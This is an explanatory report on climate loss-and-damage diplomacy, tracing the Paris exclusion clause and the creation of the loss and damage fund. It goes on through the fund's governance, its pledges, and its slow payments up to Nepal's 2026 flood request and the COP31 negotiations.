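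The exclusion clause is paragraph 51 of decision 1/CP.21, by which the COP adopted the Paris Agreement. Some early commentaries call it paragraph 52, its number in the draft. Its placement in the decision rather than the agreement matters because a treaty binds the states that join it, whereas a COP decision normally does not. Burkett explains that a decision acquires legal force only if the treaty contains a "hook", a provision authorising the conference to settle the matter. Article 8 of the agreement contains one for strengthening the Warsaw mechanism, but Burkett could find none in the UNFCCC that would give legal force to a ban on compensation claims.

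A decision can still affect how lawyers read a treaty, because under the general rules of interpretation a treaty's context includes any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding it. If a state argued that "action and support" in Article 8 included a duty to compensate, a judge would probably reject the argument because of paragraph 51. The United States therefore got most of what it wanted on this point without a clause in the treaty. Paragraph 51 can guide how Article 8 is read, but it does not change rules that come from other sources.

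Moving the exclusion out of the treaty made it somewhat easier to change, since a later COP could revise the decision without amending the agreement. But the COP works by consensus, so any country that valued the clause could block its removal. Burkett judged that the move and the rewording might on balance be a win for advocates of loss and damage. That depends on how much the deleted phrase about existing rights mattered. Payers could argue from its deletion that governments had considered protecting those rights and chosen not to. Vulnerable countries could answer that the phrase was unnecessary because a clause about Article 8 alone did not threaten their other rights. As in 1992, several of them attached declarations preserving their rights.

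### How people read the clause before 2025

Suppose a cyclone destroys an island state's only harbour in 2018, and its government sues a large emitter in an international court with jurisdiction over both.

If vulnerable countries gave up their claims in Paris, the case for using loss and damage as a precedent fails. Oquist read the clause as a waiver, protesting that it would "strip" future generations of legal rights against the countries that caused the damage. Gabbatiss wrote that it confirmed countries such as the United States "cannot be held legally responsible for loss and damage". Down To Earth had drawn much the same conclusion from the draft of 10 December, although that draft expressly protected existing rights.

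This is legally the weakest reading. Governments agreed that Article 8 provides no basis for liability or compensation, and they did not mention claims made on any other basis. The Paris texts contain no release like the one Canada gave the Soviet Union over the fallen satellite, and the vulnerable countries received no payment that could have bought one.

On one reading, the clause limits only Article 8. The island government cannot rely on that article, but it can still argue that the emitter breached its duty under general international law to prevent harm across borders. The lawyers most closely associated with this reading are Mace and Verheyen, in *Loss, Damage and Responsibility after COP21: All Options Open for the Paris Agreement* (2016). Burkett also concludes that the clause cannot close off existing routes to compensation, such as the no-harm rule and the polluter-pays principle.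 Fletcher told the press during the conference that the islands believed they already had such routes.

This reading fits the words best, but it gives claimants very little. The government would still have to show that the emitter failed to exercise due diligence and that this failure caused the loss of the harbour. It might also face the objection that the climate treaties as a whole are a special regime (*lex specialis*) that displaces the general rules. That objection does not depend on the exclusion clause, and the International Court of Justice addressed it only in 2025. *Responsibility and liability for climate loss and damage after Paris*, another early legal analysis, found that excluding liability while giving loss and damage its own article left legal and policy ambiguities.

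**Keeping compensation out of the talks.** Even if the harbour case went ahead in court, the same government would struggle to get compensation discussed at the next COP. Burkett thought that nothing legally prevented such a discussion, but that reopening the matter could damage trust between the blocs and obstruct later decisions. If a delegate raised compensation, others could reply that everyone had settled this in Paris. That reply could be effective even if it were legally wrong, because the talks need consensus and any delegation can refuse to continue.

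Later manoeuvres over the Warsaw mechanism support the view that the exclusion clause is limited in law. CSSN (2023), a network of social scientists who study climate politics, lists among the tactics used against loss and damage an attempt to place the mechanism under the authority of the Paris Agreement's parties alone, to "preclude claims of liability and compensation". The reason is apparently that the clause applies to Article 8 of the Agreement, while the UNFCCC has no equivalent, so developing countries could raise compensation in the full COP if the mechanism also answered to it. Governments that thought they had already obtained a general waiver would have had little reason to care which body oversaw the mechanism. The attempt therefore suggests that the governments behind it also saw the clause as legally limited and wanted to extend its political reach.

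The limited legal reading and the political reading are therefore compatible, and together they describe the position between 2015 and 2025 better than the idea of a waiver does. Vulnerable countries probably kept whatever claims they had but lost the easiest place to press them.

### What governments could say at home

The wording let ministers with opposite aims report success. American officials could show Congress a sentence saying that the article on loss and damage provided no basis for liability or compensation. Stern had told a press conference that liability was a red line, according to New Security Beat's *“Loss and Damage” and “Liability and Compensation”*. The administration could say it had kept to that position and still obtained a treaty that nearly every country accepted. European governments could say the same, and they also benefited because the United States had taken most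 of the blame for insisting on the exclusion.

Island ministers could announce that loss and damage had its own article in a treaty, after more than twenty years in which other governments had refused to mention it or had treated it as part of adaptation. Saint Lucia, speaking for the Caribbean Community, called the agreement a resounding triumph of multilateralism. The ministers could also say that they had given up no existing rights. This was consistent with the American account, which concerned only what Article 8 created, not what other law might require.

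Governments and campaigners outside the compromise described the clause more harshly to their publics. Nicaragua and Bolivia objected to it as an attempt to limit access to "climate justice". In *Loss and Damage*, written for the Costa Rican organisation La Ruta del Clima, Martínez Blanco (2021) called its adoption one of the most negative moments in climate diplomacy for the most vulnerable.

The absence of money was the hardest thing for an island minister to explain at home. As late as 5 December, the draft article on loss and damage contained bracketed wording on support through the UNFCCC's financial mechanism, and the draft article on finance also mentioned loss and damage. Negotiators removed both. Article 9 of the final agreement provides for finance only for mitigation and adaptation, and Obama's $30 million was only for disaster insurance. Several experts told Raman that the exclusion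 clause did not prevent governments from financing loss and damage through the climate funds, provided they did not call it compensation. It took developing countries another seven years to get agreement on a fund for loss and damage.

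## How the fund was agreed and designed, 2016 to 2023

After Paris, the Warsaw mechanism continued to produce knowledge and advice. Its executive committee followed five-year plans, helped by expert groups on particular themes, according to Climate Funds Update, a project that tracks climate finance. Official reviews of the mechanism acknowledged that developing countries urgently needed more financial support, but governments neither gave the mechanism a financial arm nor identified a source of money for loss and damage.

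At COP25 in Madrid in 2019, governments created the Santiago Network to connect developing countries with organisations that could give them technical help. For its first few years it was little more than a website, according to Carbon Brief's *COP27* (2022). Governments agreed on an advisory board in 2022 and in 2023 chose two UN offices to host the secretariat. The network provided its first technical assistance, to Vanuatu, in 2025.

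Developing countries wanted money as well as advice. One of the Warsaw mechanism's three functions was to enhance finance, and its failure to do so strengthened their demand for a separate fund. A country could learn what a cyclone had cost it and still have to borrow to rebuild. In 2023, the UNFCCC secretariat surveyed the available finance and found mostly loans and a substantial shortage of grants, especially for recovery and reconstruction.

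### The refusal at Glasgow

At COP26 in Glasgow in November 2021, the G77 asked for a new financing facility and for money to run the Santiago Network, according to Third World Resurgence's *Loss and damage finance*. Developed countries would discuss only the money for the network. According to an account published by Rising Tide, a network of climate campaigners, these countries avoided discussing the facility by saying in the loss and damage talks that it belonged under climate finance, and in the climate finance talks that it was a matter for ministers.

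On 11 November, at the final ministerial consultations, the G77 proposed text to establish a "Glasgow Loss and Damage Facility" under the Financial Mechanism, the system of funds through which the UNFCCC channels money. No version of the final agreement included the proposal (UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre, 2021). Governments instead set up the Glasgow Dialogue, a series of discussions held each June from 2022 to 2024. Five philanthropies had offered $3 million to start the facility, and the Belgian region of Wallonia committed €1 million.

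AOSIS accepted the outcome unhappily. In *The Glasgow Dialogue Must Lead To A Clear Destination*, its lead negotiator, Nicholson (2021), asked the conference president to acknowledge the G77's position, which was to establish the facility and then design it through workshops, technical papers and written submissions. Governments adopted almost exactly this sequence a year later.

### Why the refusal gave way in 2022

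In the summer of 2022, floods covered about a third of Pakistan, affected 33 million people and displaced eight million. Pakistan was chairing the G77 that year, so the country with the most visible losses also spoke for the bloc. Rich governments that had opposed the Glasgow facility arrived at COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, on the defensive. The EU negotiator Jacob Werksman said the EU was willing to support vulnerable countries because it was "the right thing to do", not because of any legal theory of compensation.

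The first fight was over the G77's proposed agenda item on funding arrangements for "addressing" loss and damage. Negotiators argued over it for 48 hours before the conference opened. *Climate negotiations kick off after smooth adoption of agendas* (Bomzan, 2022) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the United States and the EU wanted assurances that the item would have nothing to do with liability or compensation. Canada raised the need for a "broad and dynamic donor base". The Egyptian presidency proposed a longer title for the item and a statement that the conference president would read aloud. The G77 was not entirely convinced but accepted.

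According to that statement, recorded in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-seventh session*, the outcomes would be "based on cooperation and facilitation" and "would not involve liability or compensation", and governments would aim for a decision by 2024 at the latest.

Unlike the 2015 exclusion clause, this understanding covers any outcome of the new agenda item, and both the full COP and the Paris parties accepted it. This gave developed countries an exclusion under the UNFCCC itself, which they had lacked before. But it applies only to the funding arrangements, so, like the Paris clause, it does not obviously affect claims under general international law.

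Once the question of liability was settled, negotiators argued about timing. The G77 wanted governments to create a fund at once and settle the details later. Its draft, *Matters Related to Funding Arrangements for Responding to Loss and Damage* (G77 and China, 2022), circulated on 15 November, invoked equity and historical responsibility. Developed countries wanted two more years of discussion, and promoted a "mosaic" of insurance schemes, early-warning systems and development bank reforms instead of a fund. The American envoy, John Kerry, said of a fund based on compensation, "That's just not happening." Developed countries also pledged more than $300 million during the conference for what they called loss and damage, but Carbon Brief found that most of it would not immediately benefit disaster victims.

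The EU was the first large developed bloc to give way. On 16 November its climate chief, Frans Timmermans, said it was open to a new facility, and the next evening he made a formal offer. He told reporters that the EU did not favour a fund in principle but that "we can live with a fund" if nothing else would produce an agreement, as Argus Media reported. He attached three conditions:

- The fund would serve only the most vulnerable countries.
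- It would have a "broad donor base", which The New Arab's *EU proposes middle path on climate damage fund to unblock COP27 talks* (2022) took to mean that China and other large emerging emitters would contribute.
- Governments would promise more on emissions, including a phase-down of oil, gas and coal, according to Bloomberg's *EU Tries to Break COP27 Deadlock With Offer on Loss and Damage* (2022).

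The conditions on donors and recipients challenged the division between countries that the UNFCCC made in 1992. The convention requires only the wealthy countries that belonged to the OECD at the time to provide climate finance, and it allows every country then classed as developing, from China to Chad, to receive it. Some observers therefore suspected Timmermans of trying to separate the large emerging economies from the poorest states.

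His view had some support among the islands. Gaston Browne, prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, which chaired AOSIS, had suggested that China and India should pay. AOSIS's lead negotiator said this was not the group's position. The morning after Timmermans's first announcement, a negotiator from Vanuatu called the G77 "rock solid", and the heads of several of its subgroups held a joint press conference.

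Governments adopted the decision on 20 November, nearly two days late. The EU got part of what it wanted. The fund would help "particularly vulnerable" countries, a phrase from the 1992 treaty that excludes nobody by name, instead of the "most vulnerable". The text mentioned a "wide variety of sources" of money but did not require China to pay. The EU's demands on fossil fuels failed. The G77 got its fund, but the decision, the UNFCCC's *Funding arrangements for responding to loss and damage*, does not mention historical responsibility. Governments also created wider "funding arrangements" beside the fund, including sources outside the UNFCCC. Most developed countries had originally preferred such arrangements to a fund, according to QUNO (2022), the Quakers' office at the UN.

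The Pakistan floods probably would not have been enough by themselves, since the Philippines had not won a fund after Typhoon Haiyan in 2013. In 2022 the G77 stayed united behind a single demand, and because the talks work by consensus, it could prevent the conference from reaching any result. The understanding on liability had also made agreement less risky for the countries expected to pay. Once the EU changed its position, the United States would have had fewer allies if it had continued to block the fund. Agreeing also committed governments to little in the short term, since they had created an empty fund and left every difficult question about it to a committee.

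### Four disputes in the Transitional Committee

The Transitional Committee had 24 members, ten from developed and fourteen from developing countries, and it could make recommendations only by consensus. It planned four meetings in 2023. The fourth, in Aswan, Egypt, ended on 21 October without agreement on where the fund's money should come from or where to put its secretariat. The committee then accepted an offer from the United Arab Emirates, the next COP host, to hold an extra meeting in Abu Dhabi on 3 and 4 November.

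Developed countries wanted the World Bank to house the fund, arguing that this would get it running sooner and attract more money. Developing countries feared that the fund would become less accountable to the climate talks, in which every country has a voice. They eventually accepted the Bank for an interim period of four years, on eleven conditions. Among other things, the fund's board must be free to choose its director and set its own eligibility rules. The fund's governing instrument must override the Bank's policies, where appropriate, if the two differ. Countries that are not members of the Bank must be able to draw on the fund without special permission from the Bank's directors.

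The committee gave the Bank six months after COP28 to confirm that it could meet the conditions, and called for a later independent assessment of whether it had. If the Bank failed, governments could turn the fund into a separate institution. The fund also became an operating entity of the UNFCCC's Financial Mechanism, which makes it accountable to the COP. The compromise gave developing countries this status, which they had wanted at Glasgow, and gave donors an administrator they trusted.

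**Who contributes.** Developed countries kept trying to widen the range of who pays. Developing countries replied that rich countries had not met their existing climate finance promises and were trying to shift the cost. China's envoy had said at COP27 that China was already helping other countries but was not obliged to. In the committee's final text, governments invited contributions "with developed country Parties continuing to take the lead". That wording allows anyone to pay and gives rich countries the leading role, but does not set anyone's share.

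At COP27, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, proposed a 10% tax on oil and gas companies' profits, on the ground that these companies were causing the problem and benefiting from it. Carbon Brief reports an estimate that such a tax could have raised $24 billion in the first nine months of 2022. The fund is allowed to receive money from private and "innovative" sources, but governments did not adopt this tax or any other levy to finance it.

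Developed countries wanted the fund to concentrate on a limited number of particularly vulnerable countries and on a few gaps in existing aid, such as migration and non-economic losses. Developing countries wanted every developing country to be eligible for help with everything from disaster recovery to rising seas.

Gallogly-Swan, Meadway and colleagues (2023) supported the broader position in *Taking Responsibility*, a report for the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD. They compared a widely used ranking of countries by climate vulnerability with the damage disasters did in 2021 and the number of people they affected, and found large differences. One year of disasters is a weak test of a ranking of long-term risk, but the comparison does show that a fund using the ranking to decide eligibility would turn away some countries that rank as fairly safe but urgently need help after a disaster.

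The committee kept the words "particularly vulnerable" and again did not define them. Another paragraph of the decision requires the Bank to let "all developing countries" access the fund directly, which suggests that any developing country is eligible. The Lowy Institute reads the rules this way and objects that China, Indonesia and Brazil, all among the ten largest emitters, can apply. It recommends reducing a country's entitlement as its emissions and income rise.

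Developing countries failed to get developed countries to commit to filling the fund beyond their initial contributions. Gallogly-Swan and colleagues had proposed a minimum of $150 billion a year. Recorded losses in developing countries were $109 billion in 2022, excluding losses from slow changes and non-economic harm. The final texts contain no target. Even so, after the committee had adopted its recommendations, the American member said they did not reflect a consensus, because it had not been clear what members were deciding about sources of funding. The United States later withdrew this objection in writing, according to the UNFCCC's *Operationalization of the new funding arrangements for responding to loss and damage* (2023).

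Governments adopted the package at the opening plenary of COP28 in Dubai. The donors' position depends on three verbs in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-eighth session* (2024).

| Verb | Addressed to | For what | What it commits a state to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "urge" | Developed countries | To "continue to provide support" for activities that address loss and damage | No legal duty. It creates political pressure to keep helping, in any amount and through any channel |
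| "encourage" | All other countries | To provide such support or continue to provide it | No legal duty, and less pressure than "urge" |
| "invite" | No country by name, though developed countries are to keep taking the lead | Money to start up the fund | Nothing. Each state decides whether to make an offer |

In 2023, governments urged developed countries to continue providing support, but they used no verb as strong as "urged" about paying into the fund itself. A rich country that gave $20 million in flood aid directly to its neighbours every year, and nothing to the fund, would have done everything it was urged to do. The 2023 request was also weaker than those made at Glasgow and COP27, where governments had urged developed countries, along with international and private organisations, to provide "enhanced and additional" support.

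The phrase "on a voluntary basis" comes after both "urge" and "encourage" in the sentence. A developed country can therefore read it as applying to everyone, while a developing country can argue that it applies only to support from "other Parties", because it directly follows the mention of them. A footnote preserves each side's interpretation of the underlying treaties. The ambiguity has little practical effect because, on either reading, urging a state to pay does not oblige it to. Governments used "decide" in this decision for matters they wanted to settle, such as who would supervise the fund.

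The preamble to the Dubai decision states that the funding arrangements "do not involve liability or compensation". The COP27 decision that created the fund had only cited the paragraph of the conference report containing those words.

### What the governing instrument provides

The governing instrument, annexed to the Dubai decision, is the fund's constitution. It sets up a board of 26 members.

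| Group | Seats |
| --- | --- |
| Developed countries | 12 |
| Africa | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 |
| Small island developing states | 2 |
| Least developed countries | 2 |
| Another developing country | 1 |

Developing countries therefore have a majority of 14 to 12, but they cannot pass a proposal on their own. The board decides by consensus or, if every effort to reach consensus fails, by four-fifths of the members present and voting. With all 26 voting, a proposal needs 21 votes, so the fourteen developing-country members would need at least seven of the twelve from developed countries. Any six members can block a proposal. The donors can easily find six votes, while the island states and the least developed countries have only four reserved seats between them and need allies. No single government can veto a proposal on the board, whereas at a COP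 one effectively can.

The instrument lists several ways in which money might reach a country, and leaves the board to develop them:

- Direct support to a national government's budget.
- Access through national, regional or local organisations.
- Access through international bodies such as development banks and UN agencies.
- Small grants for communities and Indigenous peoples.
- Rapid payments.

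Direct access matters because other climate funds have often paid international intermediaries, which add administrative costs and may have different priorities from the recipient. The Green Climate Fund lets national organisations apply directly, but only after accreditation, which the Lowy Institute says takes years. The new fund is supposed to use a quicker test called functional equivalency. A local organisation would have to show that its safeguards achieve the same results as recognised international standards, even if its procedures differ.

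Suppose the island state that lost its harbour applies to the fund instead of suing an emitter. To qualify, it must be a particularly vulnerable developing country, and its loss must be "associated with" the adverse effects of climate change. It does not have to identify who caused the cyclone or prove that anyone was careless. When the board divides the money, it must consider the size of the disaster relative to the country's capacity, the estimated cost of rebuilding, and the need to avoid concentrating support in a few places. It must also reserve a minimum percentage for the least developed countries and small island states, but governments did not specify the percentage.

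Applying to the fund is much easier for the island than suing, but the island has no right to the money. The instrument provides for complaints about projects the fund has financed but contains no procedure for claiming a payment. The fund may also offer a very cheap loan instead of a grant, whereas a court would not ordinarily order a liable emitter to compensate a victim with a loan.

Contributions can come as grants or cheap loans from governments, companies and other sources. The fund will seek new money from contributors every four years but can accept it at any time. Developed countries had suggested separate sub-funds, each with its own rules, which would have let donors choose which kind of harm to pay for. Developing countries wanted a single pool of money shared by several programmes. The instrument allows the board to create "thematic substructures", leaving the disagreement to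 be settled later.

Neither the decision nor the instrument requires a country to give up legal claims in return for support. As in Paris, the payers excluded liability without obtaining a release from legal claims. If the island received money for its harbour and later sued, the emitter might ask a court to deduct that money from any damages, but these texts contain no waiver it could rely on.

### The opening pledges

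The committee's draft had welcomed "the offers of XXX". ECPA's *COP28 puts loss and damage fund into operation* reports that after governments adopted the package in Dubai, several announced how much they would give.

| Contributor | First announcement |
| --- | --- |
| European Union, in addition to Germany | $145 million |
| Germany | $100 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $100 million |
| United Kingdom | $51 million |
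| United States | $17.5 million |
| Japan | $10 million |

France and Italy were also among the largest contributors, according to the Lowy Institute. The final decision lists twenty governments and the European Commission. The other governments were Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Switzerland. All 21 contributors together offered $792 million for loss and damage, including $661 million for the fund.

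The United Arab Emirates counts as a developing country in the climate talks and had no obligation to provide climate finance. Its pledge gave developed countries an example of the broader donor base they had been seeking, though as host it had a particular interest in a successful opening day. It promised nearly six times as much as the United States, whose contribution was under 3% of the fund's total. Each government in Dubai chose how much to pledge, whereas the 1991 insurance proposal would have set contributions according to wealth and emissions.

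The Lowy Institute puts the initial pledges at less than 0.2% of what developing countries could need each year by 2030. That assumes a need of $400 billion, the upper end of an estimated range. At the lower end, $200 billion, the pledges would be about 0.35%. The $661 million would have covered roughly 2% of the damage from the Pakistan floods.

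## What the fund has raised and paid, 2024 to 2026

By late October 2026, almost four years after governments agreed to create it, the fund had not paid any country. News reports can give a different impression because they quote several figures for the fund's money. A government pledges an amount, often in a speech. It then signs a contribution agreement with the World Bank, which holds the money as trustee, and transfers the sum, sometimes in instalments over several years. The fund's board can then approve a grant, and the recipient country can receive it.

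### Pledged, signed, received and paid

| | February 2026 | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pledged | $817 million | $822 million (September) |
| Signed | $591 million | About $602 million (7 July) |
| Received | $445 million | $474 million (7 July) |
| Paid to countries | Nothing | Nothing (27 October) |

The February figures come from Climate Funds Update. According to Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*, written for the Third World Network, the World Bank told the board in July that it had $474 million available and was waiting for another $128 million that governments had signed for. Together these make the $602 million. The latest pledge total comes from the Lowy Institute's *Nepal’s floods will test whether loss and damage funds can actually work*. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026) confirms that no country had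 received money by 27 October. The totals vary slightly with exchange rates.

New pledges have become scarce. Governments offered $661 million in Dubai in 2023, about $112 million in 2024 and about $32 million in 2025.

A few governments account for most of the late money. As of February 2026, Italy had not signed an agreement for any of the €100 million it promised in Dubai, and France had signed for only about half of its own €100 million pledge. Their unsigned amounts made up about four-fifths of all unsigned pledges. The United Arab Emirates had signed for its full $100 million but had paid only $15 million. Germany and the United Kingdom had paid in full.

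The July total for money received included $27 million in promissory notes, which are written promises to pay on request and which the United Kingdom mostly uses. Richard Sherman, a South African board member, warned against "spending what we actually don't have", alluding to Britain's decision earlier in the year to halve its pledge to another UN climate fund, the Green Climate Fund. The World Bank's representative answered that the notes were legally binding and as good as cash.

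### The American departure

The United States had paid all of the $17.5 million it pledged. On 4 March 2025 its representative wrote that the American board member and alternate were stepping down and no American would replace them, according to The Star's *United States quits board of UN climate damage fund, letter shows* (2025). Newsday quotes an official statement that the country had withdrawn from the fund itself.

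The United States is also leaving the UNFCCC, the treaty to which the fund belongs. The Trump administration announced this on 7 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The country gave notice of its withdrawal on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notice, *United States of America* (2026). Until then the United States is still a party to the convention, though no longer to the Paris Agreement. No other country has announced that it wants to leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

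The departure cost the fund no promised money, but the fund may have lost later contributions from the largest historical emitter.

### The start-up phase

The board first met in April 2024 and spent most of that year on institutional matters, including the hosting agreement with the World Bank and the choice of a director. In Barbados in April 2025, it agreed on a first round of grants, officially called the Barbados Implementation Modalities. Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund’s first year and what comes next* describes long hours of negotiation.

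The board set aside $250 million for 2025 and 2026, all of it in grants. Each request could cover one or more countries and had to be for $5 million to $20 million. At least half the money, $125 million, must go to small island states and the least developed countries. Many members from developing countries insisted that this share should not bind the fund later, since a larger reserve for these two groups leaves less for everyone else. Developed countries had wanted loans or other instruments as well as grants, and they obtained a provision letting recipients combine the grants with such instruments afterwards.

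Under these limits, the money could pay for fifty of the smallest grants or twelve of the largest. A government with a $300 million repair bill could apply for less than 7% of that cost.

The board failed to settle the detailed rules in July 2025 and adopted most of them in October. Slides on the UNFCCC website give the request period as 15 December 2025 to 15 June 2026. The fund was supposed to differ from older ones by paying directly into national governments' budgets, but such payments were not yet possible when applications opened. The Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action* reports that the board approved them in late April 2026, less than two months before the deadline.

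By 29 June the fund had received 176 requests worth $2.8 billion. They came from 119 countries, and 81 of them were from African countries, according to the EcoLtd Group. The total was about eleven times the original $250 million, which could have financed about sixteen requests of the average size, $15.9 million.

### The July 2026 meeting

The United Nations University's *Learning Matters* forecast that the board would approve the first grants in July 2026 if everything went to plan. The board met in Manila from 8 to 10 July but did not consider the four requests its secretariat had finished processing, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti. The requests came to $77.4 million, plus $6 million in fees for overseeing the projects.

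*Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* (Hong 2026, Third World Network) gives the fullest account of the meeting, though members negotiated the main decisions in private and Hong relies partly on unnamed sources. The board asked the secretariat to bring a "starter package" of requests to the next meeting. It wanted the package to test different ways of delivering money and different kinds of response, and it stressed fair and equal treatment for all applicants. Requests left out stay in the queue.

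Members from developed countries reportedly wanted to postpone the first approvals until the March 2027 meeting. Members from developing countries refused. The board then moved its next meeting from 7–9 October to 15–18 December 2026 to give the secretariat time for the extra work.

It also allocated another $92 million for projects and $8 million for oversight fees. This raised the start-up money to $342 million, so the requests were now about eight times what was on offer. Before this decision the board had $196.5 million that it could still commit, and afterwards $96.5 million. (Palmuu says "less than a million" remained, but that does not fit the other figures in the same article.)

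Countries also argued about raising more money. Developed countries rejected a special pledging event in 2026. They also wanted the board to "encourage" new contributions, while Saudi Arabia and other developing countries insisted on "urge", the verb governments had used in Dubai when asking developed countries for support. The board adopted "urge", but this gave it no new means of making anyone pay.

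The dispute with the World Bank concerned a much smaller sum, the $7.5 million that the board had reserved to help countries prepare requests and strengthen their own systems. Board members could not agree on who should sign the grant agreements. Under the fund's contract with the Bank, an organisation that receives money must have safeguards "functionally equivalent" to those of the development banks. The board decides how to judge this, but the process must be "satisfactory to the Trustee", meaning the Bank. Hong's sources say the Bank considers the board's process not explicit enough.

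So if the Bank signed, the board would first have to certify each recipient under a process that the Bank did not accept. Sherman suggested that the board's two co-chairs sign these small agreements instead, which would avoid this requirement. The members from the EU and France objected, and the board suspended the item. Sherman described the board as "at a crisis point" because the same problem will arise with the much larger start-up grants.

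Developing countries still formally have the direct access they obtained in 2023, but the later contract lets the Bank withhold approval of the process on which that access depends.

### Nepal's request

On 26 August 2026 a mountainside collapsed and sent a flood down the Bhotekoshi and Trisuli valleys in Nepal. The disaster killed more than 1,400 people in Nepal and China and left thousands missing, according to the Associated Press report *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (Arasu, 2026). It also damaged or destroyed twelve hydropower plants in Nepal, some still under construction. Scientists at World Weather Attribution found that warming had thinned the glaciers and thawed the frozen ground that helped hold the mountain together. Others pointed to geological causes and to recent building along a dangerous river.

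Five days after the flood, Nepal's finance and environment ministers wrote to the fund asking for urgent help. The deadline for the start-up phase had passed in June, and the board had never taken an emergency decision outside its normal calendar. The fund's only procedure had eleven steps and no separate provision for emergencies. The board had also moved its October meeting, which would have taken place six weeks after the flood, to mid-December.

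Nepal lobbied board members directly and raised the matter at the United Nations. *Global backing grows for Nepal's climate aid appeal* (Mishra, 2026) reports that more than a dozen board members wanted an emergency meeting by 9 September. In the Lowy Institute's paraphrase, Nepal's government called its claim a matter of "legal and moral liability, not charity". Donors had spent three decades keeping that language out of the climate texts, but the fund could consider the request without accepting the claim of liability.

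The board held its first extraordinary meeting on 22 October, 57 days after the flood, and provisionally set aside $21.6 million. Of this, $20 million is for Nepal, the most that any start-up request can receive, and $1.6 million is for administration. Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez, the co-chair from the Dominican Republic, called the outcome "truly historic", according to AFP's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026). Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance* reports that some members had reservations and said the outcome should not be a precedent for other countries' claims.

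The board had only reserved this money, although Arasu's article calls it the fund's first payout. Nepal still had to submit a detailed proposal, and the board had to approve it. No news of an approval had appeared by early December, so the board's first scheduled chance to approve the proposal is its meeting of 15 to 18 December. The following meeting, in March 2027, is due to be in Kathmandu, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Climate loss and damage fund moves to consider urgent support for Nepal* (2026).

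Nepal's government puts the cost of recovery and reconstruction at about $4.7 billion.

| Sum | Share of Nepal's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| $20 million for Nepal | 0.43% |
| $21.6 million including administration | 0.46% |
| $102 million that Nepal had received from all donors by the end of September | 2.2% |
| Everything the fund held in July, $474 million | 10% |
| Everything governments had pledged to the fund, $822 million | 17% |

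Other donors, some of them Nepali, had already given about five times what the fund later set aside. The fund is also small compared with the damage from a single large disaster. If the board had refused all 176 earlier requests and spent its entire balance on Nepal, it would have covered only a tenth of the estimate.

Maheshwar Dhakal, a senior Nepali official who also represents the least developed countries at the fund, called the sum very small but welcomed the signal. In *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), the campaign group Fill The Fund asked for a permanent rapid-response arrangement so that the next country would not need an extraordinary meeting.

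### What negotiators struck from the Antalya text

Governments had an early chance to ask for such an arrangement at COP31 (9 to 22 November 2026). They may give the fund's board guidance on its policies and priorities each year. The EU, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand began by saying that no guidance was appropriate this time. Hong (2026) follows the negotiating text through its drafts in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*.

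| Subject | What developing countries sought | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast payment after disasters | A request that the board give priority to rapid payment and consider what should trigger it | Governments only encouraged the board to learn from the start-up phase and from its response to Nepal |
| Contributions | A call on developed countries for "new substantial, predictable and grant-based contributions" | Negotiators replaced it with a sentence on the importance of adequate and predictable resources, then dropped that too |

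China had asked for a deadline for the rapid-payment rules. The EU objected that singling them out was "micro-managing" the board. The co-chairs said the final wording covered the matter implicitly, since the board would consider it when designing its permanent model. The Arab Group also wanted a reference to the Dubai paragraph containing the word "urge", and said it was "puzzled" that wording from 2023 had become so sensitive. The EU, supported by Canada, replied that negotiators were trying to shorten the text.

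Bittle (2026) summed up Nepal's result in the headline *Nepal hoped for flood aid at COP31. It got nothing*. A COP does not normally approve individual grants, so Nepal could not have expected to receive its $20 million there, but it might have hoped for new pledges or a stronger request to donors.

This outcome is better evidence of other countries' own positions because the United States sent no delegation to Antalya. After Paris, Kaveh Guilanpour had said that many countries hid behind the United States on loss and damage. In Antalya, the EU, Canada and others opposed the stronger wording themselves.

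### What donors and recipients say

One explanation donors give for the lack of payments and of stronger commitments is that the fund is new. New Zealand called further guidance "premature" before the board had approved its first requests, and the EU said the board already had its instructions in the Dubai decision. This argument was reasonable in 2024, when the fund had no permanent staff or rules for requests. It became weaker after July 2026, when the board chose not to consider four requests that had already been processed.

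The official reason for that choice was fairness to the other applicants, a concern recipients shared. Ali Tauqeer Sheikh of Pakistan said that a request filed a minute before midnight on the last day was as good as one filed in April. The Cook Islands' member objected to a drift towards "first come first serve". A small administration may need longer to prepare a request, so an early deadline would have favoured governments with more staff.

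Ruleta Camacho-Thomas, of Antigua and Barbuda, said the board had to choose among requests only "because we do not have enough funds". Milagro Lily Matus, of Belize, argued for raising more money to meet the requests rather than making countries compete for places in the queue.

Donors also want more kinds of contributor. In Antalya, Switzerland asked that any sentence on resources refer to all sources, as the governing instrument does. In July the board's co-chairs had proposed looking beyond the existing 27 contributors to other governments, companies and new sources of revenue, but the final decision omitted this. Saudi Arabia's member, Tamim Alothimin, said that developed countries had legal obligations to provide finance and cautioned against diluting them. The fund could use more contributors, but recruiting them is slow, and a shortage of contributors doesn't explain why Italy had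 not signed for money it offered in 2023.

### Too little money or too slow a procedure

We can roughly separate the two causes by comparing the $2.8 billion in requests with what governments had pledged by September and what the Bank held in July.

| Part of the requested sum | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than governments had pledged | About $1,980 million | 71% |
| Pledged but not received | About $350 million | 12% |
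| Received but not paid out | About $470 million | 17% |

On this count, even a perfectly efficient board would have left 83% of the requested money unpaid, because the fund did not have it. The fund's own procedure accounts for at most 17% of the shortfall. The true figure is lower, since the $474 million must also cover fees and running costs, and some requests may not deserve approval.

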